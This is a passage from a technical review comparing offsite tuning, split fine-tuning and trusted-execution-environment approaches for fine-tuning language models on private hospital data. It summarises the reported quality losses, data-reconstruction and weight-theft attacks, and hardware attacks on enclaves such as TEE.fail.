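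WikiText is the only test in this group that uses running text. For perplexity, it makes more sense to calculate the share of the gain kept from the logarithm, which is the average loss. Direct fine-tuning lowers GPT2-XL's perplexity from 20.44 to 13.58. The original method with distillation reaches 14.94, a share of 77%. ScaleOT with its default settings reaches 15.95, or 61%, although it keeps 93% of the gain on the question-answering average. Without the step that compresses the attention matrices, it reaches 14.60, or 82%. Yao and colleagues call this uncompressed version nearly lossless, which is true of the question-answering average, but it loses about a fifth of the gain on WikiText.

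### Distillation, compression and adapter layers

The benefit of distillation depends heavily on the model. On WikiText, it raises the share from 83% to 95% for OPT-1.3B and from 9% to 77% for GPT2-XL. The two emulators keep similar proportions of the middle section, 40% and 36%, so the proportion removed does not explain the difference. But GPT2-XL is twice as deep, and its emulator leaves out 28 layers, compared with 12 for OPT's. Perhaps the errors accumulate over more gaps. If so, providers of deep models would need distillation most, and for large models it is also the step that takes the most compute.

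Compressing the attention matrices in ScaleOT is meant to weaken the emulator without much reducing the plug-in model's performance. For OPT-1.3B, the plug-in average falls only from 50.3% to 49.9%. For LLaMA-7B, it falls from 61.2% to 58.2%, which loses about a quarter of the improvement over the untuned model, and the WebQuestions score drops by 9.5 points. Yao and colleagues describe the performance loss as minimal, which is true of the smaller models they tested but not of LLaMA-7B.

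The ablation in *GradOT* shows a similar trade-off. Cutting only feed-forward channels gave the best plug-in scores on OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, but left the tuned emulator within two points of the plug-in model. Compressing only the attention matrices widened that gap to 2.6–3.4 points, but lowered the plug-in model's scores by up to three points.

GradOT's results also depend on its public question-answering examples, which resemble the tests. When WikiText replaced those examples, the results were clearly worse than with the user's own kind of data. A provider serving a hospital may have no public text that closely resembles patient records.

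The number and position of the adapter layers seem to matter less once they cover both ends of the model. Yao and colleagues found that performance improved as they trained more layers, up to four, but training eight was no better. The importance scores they gave the layers varied a lot between OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-7B, but the first layer ranked high in both, which fits the earlier finding that training only the last few layers works worse.

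### Models of 7 and 13 billion parameters

Researchers have also tested these methods on larger models, with what look like good results.

| Average over eight tests | OPT-6.7B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 48.4% | 49.8% |
| Even spacing, no distillation | 53.0% | 54.1% |
| CRaSh | 55.3% | 57.1% |
| GradOT | 55.4% | 58.2% |
| ScaleOT | 55.5% | 58.2% |
| ScaleOT without attention compression | 56.8% | 61.2% |
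| Direct fine-tuning | not reported | not reported |

The share kept can't be calculated for the last row. Xiao and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to fine-tune their larger models directly or to distill emulators for them, and *GradOT* and *ScaleOT* give no direct fine-tuning scores at this size either. *GradOT* also gives none for LLaMA-13B, which it covers on four tests. Its method raised that model's score from 43.9% to 50.1% on ARC-Challenge and from 0.0% to 48.1% on WebQuestions. These results show that offsite tuning helps larger models, but not how much quality it loses compared with direct fine-tuning.

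It also doesn't help on every test. With evenly spaced layers, LLaMA-7B's score on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 89.7% to 83.5%.

The hospital most needs to know how offsite tuning compares with tuning a smaller model on its own machines, and the OPT results allow a rough comparison. Directly fine-tuned OPT-1.3B averages 49.9%, which is better than the untuned 6.7-billion-parameter model but three to seven points worse than the larger model's plug-in versions. This seems to favour offsite tuning, but a user who can train against GradOT's emulator for OPT-6.7B has enough memory for about 5 billion weights, and so could tune an intact open model of that size instead. None of these papers compares offsite tuning with that option.

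### FedProxy's lower figures

*FedProxy* does report direct fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters, and its figures are far less favourable. It studies federated fine-tuning, in which several organisations train on their own data and a server combines the results. It uses two models, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the second of which was already trained to follow instructions. The tests cover four question-answering datasets and four tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark that includes judging a sentence's sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another.

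Besides ordinary offsite tuning, the researchers ran two federated versions from 2024. FedOT, like the original, trains the first two and last two layers. FedBiOT trains the last four and uses bi-level optimisation, which nests one optimisation problem inside another. The table gives the scores with 30% of the model removed. For the federated versions, four organisations each had the same kind of data. The share kept is in brackets.

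| | Untuned | Direct fine-tuning | Offsite tuning | FedOT | FedBiOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, question answering | 46.0% | 65.9% | 48.2% (11%) | 48.3% (11%) | 46.4% (2%) |
| LLaMA2-7B, GLUE | 54.9% | 88.6% | 56.5% (5%) | 58.8% (12%) | 66.9% (35%) |
| Mistral-7B, question answering | 60.2% | 69.4% | 62.5% (26%) | 63.9% (41%) | 61.6% (16%) |
| Mistral-7B, GLUE | 72.9% | 90.7% | 79.6% (38%) | 80.2% (41%) | 77.1% (24%) |

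When researchers removed half the model, ordinary offsite tuning kept between 1% and 13%. When eight organisations each had a different dataset, LLaMA2-7B tuned with FedBiOT had a lower average question-answering score than the untuned model.

Federation does not explain the shortfall, since ordinary offsite tuning has it too. Part of the explanation is that direct fine-tuning helps these models much more than it helped OPT-1.3B. On OpenBookQA, direct fine-tuning improved LLaMA2-7B by 20 points, compared with eight for OPT-1.3B. Offsite tuning improved LLaMA2-7B by 4.0 points, close to the 4.8 points that LLaMA-7B gained with evenly spaced layers in *GradOT*. ScaleOT's best result for LLaMA-7B on that test, a gain of 12.6 points, would be less than two-thirds of a 20-point gain. The two LLaMA models differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but the missing row in the earlier tables may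 well conceal a large loss.

The training set-up is probably also to blame. *FedProxy* uses one learning rate and one LoRA rank for every method, whereas the earlier studies tried five learning rates and kept the best. Its offsite-tuning baselines train about 9.5 million parameters, an eighth as many as direct fine-tuning, and may need a higher learning rate. The result on SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, looks especially odd. Untuned LLaMA2-7B scores 49.5%, about the same as guessing, and scores 49.4% after offsite tuning on 5,000 examples. FedBiOT, which trains only the last four layers, reaches 90.0%. Either the adapter at both ends of the model hardly learned anything, or it learned something that worked only with the emulator. The tuned emulator's score would show which, but *FedProxy* does not give it for this baseline.

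The researchers attribute the quality loss to the design of offsite tuning. To test whether the method simply trains too few weights, they let FedOT's users train the emulator as well as the adapter. With half the model removed, LLaMA2-7B's overall average rose only from 53.0% to 53.1%. This is some evidence that the adapter's small size was not the cause, but it doesn't settle whether the learning rate was.

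FedProxy's method trains every layer of a shortened model and copies all of them back into the original. With half of LLaMA2-7B removed, it averages 59.4% on question answering, which the researchers describe as 90.1% of the directly tuned model's performance. The untuned model already reaches 70% by the same measure, so the method keeps 67% of the gain from direct tuning. On GLUE, it keeps 76%. These results are still much better than any of the baselines.

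The improvement hurts the provider, because the shortened model becomes good enough to use. After tuning, it scores 86.0% on GLUE by itself, while the provider's full model with the new layers scores 80.4%. The difference is in the same direction but smaller for Mistral-7B. A user with these tasks would be better off keeping the shortened model, which the second condition in Xiao and colleagues is supposed to prevent. The paper's case for protecting the provider's model relies mainly on the shortened model being weak before tuning.

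For a well-tuned four-layer adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model, the true quality loss probably lies between *FedProxy*'s figures and those for OPT-1.3B. That range is wide, but one experiment that fine-tuned the same model both offsite and directly, with a separate learning-rate search for each method, could narrow it a lot.

### Models and tasks without results

Most of the evidence comes from base models released between 2019 and 2023, which had no training in following instructions. The only exception in the experiments above is Mistral-7B-Instruct, which kept at most 41% of the gain with the offsite-tuning methods. None of those experiments uses a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, or a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word-piece through only a few of its many sub-networks. In a mixture-of-experts model, even a small mismatch in the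 activations could send a word-piece to sub-networks that the adapter didn't train with.

No one has measured the share for a 70-billion-parameter model either. The *GradOT* researchers wanted to test one but lacked the resources. The nearest result comes from *Zero Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates* (2025), which trained an image encoder against a small surrogate and then plugged it into Llama-70B. The aim was to make training cheaper, and the researchers had the model's weights. The result suggests that a component trained on a smaller stand-in can be useful to a model of that size. But an image encoder sits in front of the language model, so the result tells us little about an adapter whose last layers have to work with the output of the layers the owner withholds.

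The emulators in these experiments are also large. Xiao and colleagues kept 36% of the middle layers for GPT2-XL and 64% for OPT-6.7B, and they acknowledge that even a third would be huge for a model like GPT-3. Nobody has shown that a provider could send out, say, a tenth of a model and still get a useful adapter back.

For the hospital, the most serious gap in these tests is long-form writing. Most of them only require the model to rank the right answer above a few wrong ones, so a small push in the right direction is enough. A medical report is hundreds of word-pieces long, and each depends on the ones before it, so errors from a mismatch between the adapter and the real middle layers could compound. *PrivTune* (2025), a paper on private fine-tuning shared between a user's device and the cloud, compares its own method with ScaleOT and FedBiOT and includes two text-generation datasets.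 It mainly criticizes those two methods because privacy attacks succeed against them too often, not because of the quality of their writing.

LLEOT, the newest method, changes these findings little. Zhong and colleagues claim in their abstract that it achieves strong adaptation with a much less useful emulator, but the abstract gives no scores to compare with those of other methods.

Reinforcement learning would be harder still. In ordinary fine-tuning, the examples contain the right answers, so it matters little that every emulator described so far is deliberately bad at producing them. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own attempts. The user's attempts would have to come from the emulator, and if it almost never solved the problem, there would be almost nothing to reward. The emulator would also make mistakes that the full model wouldn't, and the adapter would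 learn to avoid those.

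## Split fine-tuning between user and provider

In split fine-tuning, the provider's layers stay on the provider's machine, which exchanges activations and gradients with the user's machine at every training step. The user's examples pass through the real layers, so the method needs no emulator. It therefore avoids training against one network and then switching to another, which causes much of the quality loss in offsite tuning. Its weak point is that the exchanged activations and gradients carry a lot of information about the user's data.

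### One training step

The provider cuts the model between two layers and gives the user everything before the cut. This includes the embedding layer, which turns word-pieces into lists of numbers, and usually a few of the layers that follow. In the two-part split, a hospital runs a batch of patient records through these layers and sends the resulting activations to the provider, along with the labels. The provider runs the activations through the rest of the model, calculates the loss and runs the backward pass to the cut. It then returns the gradient for the activations at the cut, which the hospital uses to finish the backward pass through its own layers.

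The U-shaped split has another cut near the end of the model. In the notation of offsite tuning, the user holds $A_1$ and $A_2$, and the provider holds the original middle section $E$. One step takes four messages:

1. The hospital computes $h_1 = A_1(x)$ and sends $h_1$ to the provider.
2. The provider computes $h_2 = E(h_1)$ and sends $h_2$ back.
3. The hospital runs $A_2$, calculates the loss from its own labels and sends the provider the gradient for $h_2$.
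4. The provider works back through $E$ and returns the gradient for $h_1$, which the hospital uses to update $A_1$.

Liu and colleagues point out that the U-shaped split doubles the traffic, because the two-part split takes only two messages. But the U-shaped split keeps the labels with the hospital.

### Labels that contain the text

A language model's labels are its training text shifted by one position. If a record reads "biopsy shows malignant cells", the labels are "shows malignant cells", so a provider that receives them gets all but the first word.

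In *A Split-and-Privatize Framework for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to let the user keep the labels without holding the last layers. In their design, called SAP, the provider runs the model to the end and sends its output to the user, who calculates the loss and returns the gradient for that output. *PrivTune* uses the same procedure.

But this gradient gives the labels away. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting categories or word-pieces, the gradient for the score $s(t)$ of each candidate $t$ is

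$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s(t)} = p_t - \mathbf{1}[t = y],$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to that candidate, $y$ is the right answer, and the last term is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. Only the right answer has a negative gradient, so the provider can find it by checking the signs. SAP's experiments use classifiers, for which this would reveal one category per text. *PrivTune* also has experiments in which Mistral-7B and Llama-3 learn to write answers, and there it would reveal every word-piece the model trains on. Neither paper tests this.

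### Where the trained parameters sit

The user, the provider or both can train their own layers. *VFLAIR-LLM* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a software framework and benchmark for split learning, found that training both sides' layers gave better results than training only the user's, but took longer. When only the user's layers were trained, the U-shaped split did better than the two-part split because it gave the user more layers to train.

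In *PrivTune* and in SAP's standard version, the user's layers stay frozen and the LoRA matrices are in the provider's layers. The provider therefore ends up with the whole adapter, while the hospital still has only the few layers it received at the start, unchanged.

PrivPair, which Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, does the opposite. It freezes the provider's middle section, and the user trains the first five layers and the last one. The user uploads the trained layers at the end of each round so that the provider has a complete model it can run on its own. If the hospital skipped the upload, it would keep the trained layers to itself, and neither side could run the finished model without the other.

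### Why an exact split loses no quality

The gradient for the user's first layers follows the same chain-rule formula as in offsite tuning, except that the middle factor comes from the real section $E$ instead of the emulator $E^*$. The provider calculates that factor, and the user calculates the other two. A single machine running the whole model would multiply the same factors, so splitting the model doesn't change the gradient, apart from rounding.

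Yan, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, expect a split to reduce accuracy slightly because each user fine-tunes only part of the model. But in the workflow they describe, the server fine-tunes the rest, so the user and server together train the whole model. Any loss of accuracy would need another cause, such as freezing some layers.

The experiments fit this explanation. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters and 24 layers, on SST, the film-review test. Centralised fine-tuning reached 95.89% accuracy, and splitting off the embedding layer without adding noise did not lower it. When they gave the user eight more layers and froze them, accuracy fell to 95.21%, or about six more mistakes on 872 test sentences.

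Compression is one of several ways split fine-tuning can lose accuracy in practice. To reduce traffic, the two sides can store each activation less precisely or send only the largest values, but then the provider's layers receive slightly wrong inputs and return slightly wrong gradients. Gu and colleagues tried dropping 95% to 98% of the values to protect the user's data, rather than to save bandwidth. All four versions finished in the bottom six of 19 in their combined ranking of privacy and accuracy on SST.

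Training with many users can also reduce quality. If users take turns, later users may overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. If they train at the same time, a server typically averages their layers after several steps. By then, each user's layers have adapted to that user's data, so their average differs from what training on the pooled data would have produced. Liu and colleagues report that the problem gets worse as users' data become less alike.

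Jin and colleagues found little loss in going from one user to 64, with no score changing by more than about two points. But they made the 64 users by dividing up one dataset. Hospitals with different patients and different ways of writing notes would be a harder test.

### What a curious provider can reconstruct

The largest losses come from noise that users add to hide their data. The activations need some protection because the provider built the user's layers, so it knows exactly how they work and can search for text that would produce the activations it received.

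If the user holds only the embedding layer, recovering the text is trivial because each word-piece has its own fixed list of numbers. Shen and colleagues recovered up to 100% of the text this way. Each further layer on the user's side mixes in more information from the surrounding words, and their attack recovered only 23% of the word-pieces when the user held eight layers. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, *PrivTune* reports an average attack success rate of 83% when the user holds three layers and 52% when the user holds five.

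These figures probably make depth look more protective than it is. Jin and colleagues also gave the user the first five layers, but they ran a stronger attack from 2024 called BiSR. It combines a decoder trained on activations with a search for text that produces matching gradients. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures how many individual words two texts share, with 1 meaning that all the words match. Without any protection, BiSR scored between 0.95 and 1.00 for all four models and all three datasets, including one of mental health conversations. The decoder had the advantage of training on 512 examples from the same dataset, while a provider attacking a hospital would have to find similar records elsewhere.

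The U-shaped split has another weakness. The provider sends $h_2$ to the user but has its own copy of the last layers, so it can run them on $h_2$ and read the model's predictions for each next word. Without any searching, this scored 0.65 to 0.71 on the mental health conversations, but only 0.05 to 0.13 on two datasets of short customer requests. The predictions improve during training, since fine-tuning teaches the model to predict this kind of text. The user can't prevent this by keeping the newly trained last layers private, because fine-tuning changes them so little that the provider's old copy still works.

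Nearly all attack research on split fine-tuning assumes that the provider is the attacker. That is true of the five attacks in Gu and colleagues, the six in *PrivTune* and the four in Jin and colleagues. Shen and colleagues say that the user may be curious about the provider's weights and aim to keep most of them hidden, but they only test attacks on the user's data. These papers therefore provide little evidence about whether users could copy the provider's part of the model.

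### What it costs to hide the data

SAP adds random noise to the numbers for each word-piece and then replaces the result with the nearest real word-piece. The noise follows a relaxed form of differential privacy, in which for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and any output $z$,

$$\Pr[M(x) = z] \le e^{\eta\, d(x, x')}\,\Pr[M(x') = z].$$

Here $M$ is the noisy process, $d$ is the distance between the inputs, and a smaller $\eta$ means more noise. The noise makes similar words hard to tell apart, but very different words can remain distinguishable.

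When the user holds only the embedding layer, stronger protection greatly reduces accuracy. With $\eta = 70$, Shen and colleagues kept 95.3% accuracy on SST, but their attack still recovered 96% of the word-pieces. With $\eta = 45$, the attack recovered 49%, but accuracy fell to 80.8%, where guessing would score about 50%.

Their abstract reports a much better result, a 62% gain in privacy for a 1% loss of performance, from a version in which the user holds six more layers, a quarter of the total. In that version, the attack failed on 59% of the word-pieces even without noise, so the noise added only about three percentage points.

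Shen and colleagues also found that noise protects a text less if the user sends that text more than once. When the user's embedding layer was trainable, the user had to send a new noisy version of each text in every pass through the data. The attacker could combine its guesses from all the versions, and the share of word-pieces it recovered rose from 49% to 82% with $\eta = 45$.

One way to preserve accuracy is to add less noise to the words that matter most for the task. In SAP, these are words that are common in one category and rare in the others. On a set of financial news sentences, adding less noise to them reduced the accuracy loss from 6.2 to 3.7 points with almost no change in the share of words recovered. *PrivTune* scales its noise in a similar way. This could be the wrong choice for a hospital. If the task were to sort pathology reports, "malignant" would be one of the least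 protected words, but recovering it would count the same as recovering "the" in an average success rate.

*PrivTune* also sets the direction of the noise. For each word-piece, the user's device calculates a shift that makes its activations less like those of its closest neighbours and more like those of words a few steps further away. It then adds random noise centred on that shift. With RoBERTa-Large on SST, this reduced the average success rate of three reconstruction attacks to 10% and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

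The paper's conclusion attributes that result to Llama-3, but its table shows a less favourable result for that model. Reducing the attacks' success rate to 8% lowered the model's score by 6.5 points, and with a drop of 2.8 points the attacks still succeeded 41% of the time. The researchers also assume that the provider doesn't know which method the user applies, which is hard to rely on once the method is public.

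Jin and colleagues argue that noise alone can't work well for language models. The model itself is the provider's best decoder, and noise strong enough to stop it from predicting the text also stops it from learning to predict it. Their method, PrivPair, adds a small trained network that disguises the activations before they go to the provider, and another small network that corrects what the provider sends back. Both networks stay with the user. The provider's layers stay frozen, since otherwise they would adapt to the disguised activations and work worse without the disguise.

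The table gives accuracy on Banking77, a test in which the model matches each customer request to one of 77 purposes. The figures in brackets are the share of the gain from tuning the whole model that is kept.

| | Untuned | Whole model tuned | Split, no protection | Split, random noise on activations | PrivPair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.5% | 64.5% | 64.4% (100%) | 48.8% (38%) | 62.2% (91%) |
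| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 71.1% | 70.9% (99%) | 52.5% (−10%) | 66.4% (72%) |
| Ministral-3-8B | 66.5% | 80.4% | 77.9% (82%) | 67.0% (4%) | 75.9% (68%) |
| Ministral-3-14B | 67.6% | 78.4% | 76.9% (86%) | 70.7% (29%) | 75.1% (69%) |

Each score comes from 1,024 requests, so a difference of one or two points may be due to chance. Across all three datasets, the unprotected split kept about 80% or more of the gain while training only six layers, and PrivPair kept between 68% and 96%. These shares are much higher than those *FedProxy* found for offsite tuning at a similar model size, although the tasks differ.

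Random noise removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning on Banking77, and BiSR still scored 0.97 or more. On the mental health conversations, Jin and colleagues used five times as much noise with the largest model, and BiSR scored 0.99. When they added the noise to the embeddings instead, BiSR always scored at least 0.81. With PrivPair, BiSR scored at most 0.12 on Banking77 and 0.27 on the mental health conversations.

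PrivPair's results may not hold against a more determined provider. Jin and colleagues did not retrain BiSR's decoder to handle the disguise, reasoning that the provider would have no examples to train it on. But to set up the two small networks, the user runs public text through the model both with and without the disguise. Because the middle layers are on the provider's machine, the provider would apparently receive both the plain and the disguised activations for the same text, and could save them as training examples.

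Gu and colleagues also found that trained defences generally beat random noise. The best of the nine they tested trains an extra component to limit how much information about the text gets past the cut. Replacing words worked reasonably well for sorting short reviews but much worse for writing, mathematics and code, where the details of the input matter more. Long medical reports are probably closer to those harder tasks.

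### Who holds the last layers

A hospital that wants to keep its labels and finished reports from the provider needs the U-shaped split. It must then hold the last layers both to train the model and to run it afterwards, which raises the question of whether the provider has really kept its model to itself.

The provider has given away some of the weights. With the cuts Jin and colleagues use, a user of Llama-3.1-8B would hold only six of the 32 layers, but also the two large tables that convert word-pieces into numbers and back. The six layers and two tables together make up about 29% of the weights. The provider can't take these weights back, and it won't have the trained versions unless the user uploads them.

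The provider keeps the capability, at least at first, because the user's layers are useless without the middle section, which the model needs for every word-piece it writes. If the provider stops responding, the hospital's reports stop too. This gives the provider more control than in offsite tuning, where the user can run a crude version of the model alone. But the user also sees $h_2$ for any input it chooses, which reveals much more about the middle section than written answers would. The provider also no longer normally sees the finished text when serving the model.

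The provider could keep the last layers by using the two-part split, but it would then produce every report and could read them all. So the answer depends partly on how much privacy the user wants. Shen and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both recommend giving the user more of the early layers, if the user's computers can handle them, to improve the balance between privacy and accuracy. But the provider can't keep those extra layers secret once the hospital has them, and the results with BiSR suggest that the hospital may gain less privacy than those recommendations imply.

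## Fine-tuning inside a trusted execution environment

The main weaknesses of offsite tuning and split fine-tuning come from keeping the model and the data on separate machines. In a trusted execution environment, or enclave, the hospital's records and the provider's full model are on one machine, in a protected area that neither the hospital, the provider, nor the company running the machine can read.

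### What the hardware protects

Cloud companies usually rent out virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor shares the physical machine between them and can normally read all their memory. Confidential virtual machines take that ability away. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's version works. A small separate processor on the chip generates a key for each virtual machine and gives it to the memory controller, which encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor never gets the key, but it still decides where in memory the data goes, so it could swap one encrypted page for another or put back an old one. To detect this kind of tampering, the processor checks memory accesses against a table. The hypervisor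 can still shut the virtual machine down at any time, and SEV-SNP does not try to prevent that.

Large language models also need GPUs, and Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which arrived with the H100, extends the protection to them. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), this mode encrypts the data and commands that pass between the processor and the GPU. On Blackwell systems with several GPUs, it also encrypts what the GPUs send each other over NVLink, a fast connection between them. The paper describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory too. For the older H100 and H200, *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) says only that they isolate GPU memory from the rest of the machine.

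Encryption is not much use to the hospital or the provider unless they know which software is running inside the confidential virtual machine. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a hash of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes, and signs it with a key that depends on secrets built into the chip. The GPU signs a similar report about itself. Anyone can check the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compare the fingerprints with the ones they expect.

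A fingerprint identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. Asad and colleagues point out that a program with a backdoor still gets a valid report. So someone both parties trust has to read the code.

### A fine-tuning job from start to finish

Schambach and colleagues' system, EnclaveX, covers inference, training and fine-tuning in its design, although their experiments only test inference. It assumes a single user who distrusts the cloud company. In a fine-tuning job between a hospital and a provider, both have something to hide, so the steps would be roughly as follows:

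1. The two parties agree on a training program and note its fingerprint. The provider uploads its weights and the hospital its records, each encrypted with a key that the owner keeps.
2. The confidential virtual machine starts and generates a fresh public key. The processor signs a report that contains this key and the software's fingerprint, and the GPU signs its own report.
3. The provider and the hospital each check the reports. If anything is wrong, they stop.
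4. Each party encrypts its secret key so that only this virtual machine can read it, and sends it over.
5. The program decrypts the weights and records, trains the model and writes out only what the parties agreed, perhaps the adapter and a few test scores.

EnclaveX uses a separate service, running in its own enclave, to check reports and release keys. Users check that service once and give it a policy listing the software they accept. In a two-party job, the service could hold both keys and release them only if the reports satisfied both policies.

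EnclaveX also gives the keys to the training program rather than to the whole virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues explain that many cloud companies manage customers' software with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine. The hardware would treat this as a legitimate request. EnclaveX therefore measures the program separately before releasing any keys to it, and disables the functions that would let an administrator copy its memory.

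The last step depends on the agreed program. If the hospital could supply its own training script, the script could write the provider's weights into a file and label it an adapter. A fixed program prevents this, and a limit on output size adds some protection. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a 20-megabyte file could carry at most one eight-hundredth of the model. The hospital also risks exposing patient records to the provider, because an adapter can memorise passages from them. It might want the adapter to stay in the enclave, or to leave only in a form that the provider can't read.

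Fine-tuning in an enclave should not reduce the model's quality, because the same program does the same calculations with the same weights and data. The hardware decrypts the numbers exactly before using them. Confidential mode blocks one way of sending data to several GPUs at once, so some software has to combine the GPUs' results differently. This could change the rounding, but there is no reason to expect it to make the model worse. Asad and Grunseid trained models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters on eight confidential GPUs, but measured speed, not quality.

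Unlike with an emulator, the hospital can also compare training settings on the real model, and it can use reinforcement learning because the full model generates the attempts. If the provider also serves the finished model from an enclave, new patient notes get the same protection as the training records.

### In the cloud or on the user's premises

If the enclave is in a data centre, it mainly protects the hospital's records from the provider and the cloud company. A provider that rents the machines also gets some protection for its weights, but this matters less if the provider already runs its model there without an enclave.

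In the other arrangement, the provider ships encrypted weights to a server that the hospital owns. The records never leave the building, and the hospital can cut the server's internet connection if it suspects the provider's software of sending data out. The enclave is now needed mainly to stop the hospital from reading the weights.

This second arrangement appeals to companies that worry about exposing secrets to competitors or about the legal risks of sharing confidential data, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026). The paper also mentions cars and robots, which can't wait for a remote server to respond.

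The large cloud companies already sell the hardware for the first arrangement. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all promoting confidential computing for AI by 2024. In May 2025, Google announced confidential machines with H100 GPUs for both training and inference.

Such an offer lets a customer bring an open model and fine-tune it privately. To fine-tune a proprietary model there, the customer also needs the model's owner to release the weights to the enclave and agree to a training program. Even if a cloud company says it supports confidential training, its customers may not be able to tune a particular closed model. They may not be able to tune an encrypted model on their own premises either, because a package built to run a model may not include a way to train it. Before buying one, the hospital would have to ask whether it could fine-tune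 the model and who would keep the adapter.

### Shielding only part of the model

Many GPUs have no confidential mode, and those that do are expensive. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in June 2024, compared with less than $2,000 for an RTX 4090, a consumer card without the feature. Running the whole model in the processor's enclave avoids the need for a confidential GPU but can be 50 times slower. Several research groups have therefore tried to keep a small part of the model in the enclave and run the rest on an ordinary GPU, where the machine's owner can see it.

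The part of the model left outside the enclave tends to reveal too much. Li and colleagues reviewed designs from 2018 to 2023 and attacked one of each main type. Some protected the first, middle or last layers, while others protected the largest weights or the non-linear operations. The attacker had the exposed weights, a public model like the one the owner had started from, and queries equal in number to less than 1% of the training data. Stolen copies were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as those made when the enclave hid everything. With no protection, they were 4.57 times as accurate.

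Li and colleagues blame the practice of training the whole model on private data before choosing which layers to hide, because the training leaves traces in every layer. Their method starts with a public model, adds small private slices, trains only those slices and keeps them all in the enclave. They report that this gives the same protection as hiding the whole model but takes a tenth of the computation, and extend the method to language models with LoRA.

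This would suit a company that wants to keep its adaptation of an open model secret. It can't help a provider that wants to hide the base model, because the base model runs unprotected.

*TransLinkGuard* takes a different approach and disguises most of the weights. Its designers claim in *TransLinkGuard* (2024) that the protected model works only if the enclave authorises each request. As Saini and colleagues explain, the owner shuffles the weights into a secret order that only the enclave knows. At one point in each layer, the enclave takes the activations $a$, adds a random mask $m$ and reorders the result with a secret permutation $\rho$. The GPU multiplies this by the shuffled weights $\rho^{\top}W$, which gives

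$$(a + m)\rho \cdot \rho^{\top}W = aW + mW.$$

The enclave subtracts $mW$ and is left with the right answer, $aW$.

Calculating $mW$ for a new mask takes as much work as the multiplication the enclave was meant to avoid. A practical version therefore prepares a few masks and their products in advance and mixes them in random proportions. Every mask it uses is then a combination of the same few, and Saini and colleagues exploited this to recover the secret order and the weights. Their attack took about six minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B. They assumed that the enclave hardware worked perfectly, so better hardware security would not have stopped the attack.

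*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that many other disguises combine four operations: shuffling the columns of a weight matrix, rescaling them, changing a few entries, and adding a simple low-rank pattern. Much of each column's direction survives all four, so an attacker can match it with the public model the owner started from. The resulting copies performed well, although the largest model tested had only 1.5 billion parameters. A base model with no public relative should be harder to attack this way, but Saini and colleagues' attack doesn't need a public relative.

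CoreGuard is another defence against the theft of language models from users' devices. According to the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), the concern is that a thief could build on a stolen model's general reasoning ability for other tasks. A provider with a valuable base model has the same concern.

All these designs are for running finished models. To support fine-tuning, they would have to protect the backward pass as well as the forward one. TransLinkGuard's prepared products also depend on $W$ staying the same, which is true with LoRA but not if training changes the original weights.

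### TEE.fail and its forerunners

Putting the whole model in an enclave avoids these leaks, but both parties then depend on the chip's security. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory.

The attacks exploit the way server chips encrypt memory. Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result, so someone watching the connection can recognise repeated values. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers did not have this weakness. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that the change in encryption let Intel increase the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

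SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes the first attack in the table. KU Leuven describes the second, Battering RAM, which its researchers helped develop. SGX is an older Intel enclave that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Memory type** | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| **Systems affected** | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
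| **What the researchers obtained** | A key for signing attestation reports | Access to protected memory | Intel attestation keys, and a signing key from inside an AMD virtual machine |
| **Cost of equipment** | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| **Access needed** | Physical access to the server | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Physical access and control of the operating system |

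TEE.fail matters most for AI because Nvidia's confidential mode relies on confidential virtual machines such as TDX. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel machine that had passed attestation as fully up to date, which let them sign attestation reports for unprotected software. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI programs outside any enclave, by presenting a GPU report from a different computer as their own. Earlier research had estimated that the equipment for this kind of attack cost about $170,000.

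EnclaveX shows how easily a system's designers can assume too much. Schambach and colleagues say they designed it to withstand attackers who probe the memory, but they built it on TDX, which TEE.fail breaks by probing the memory.

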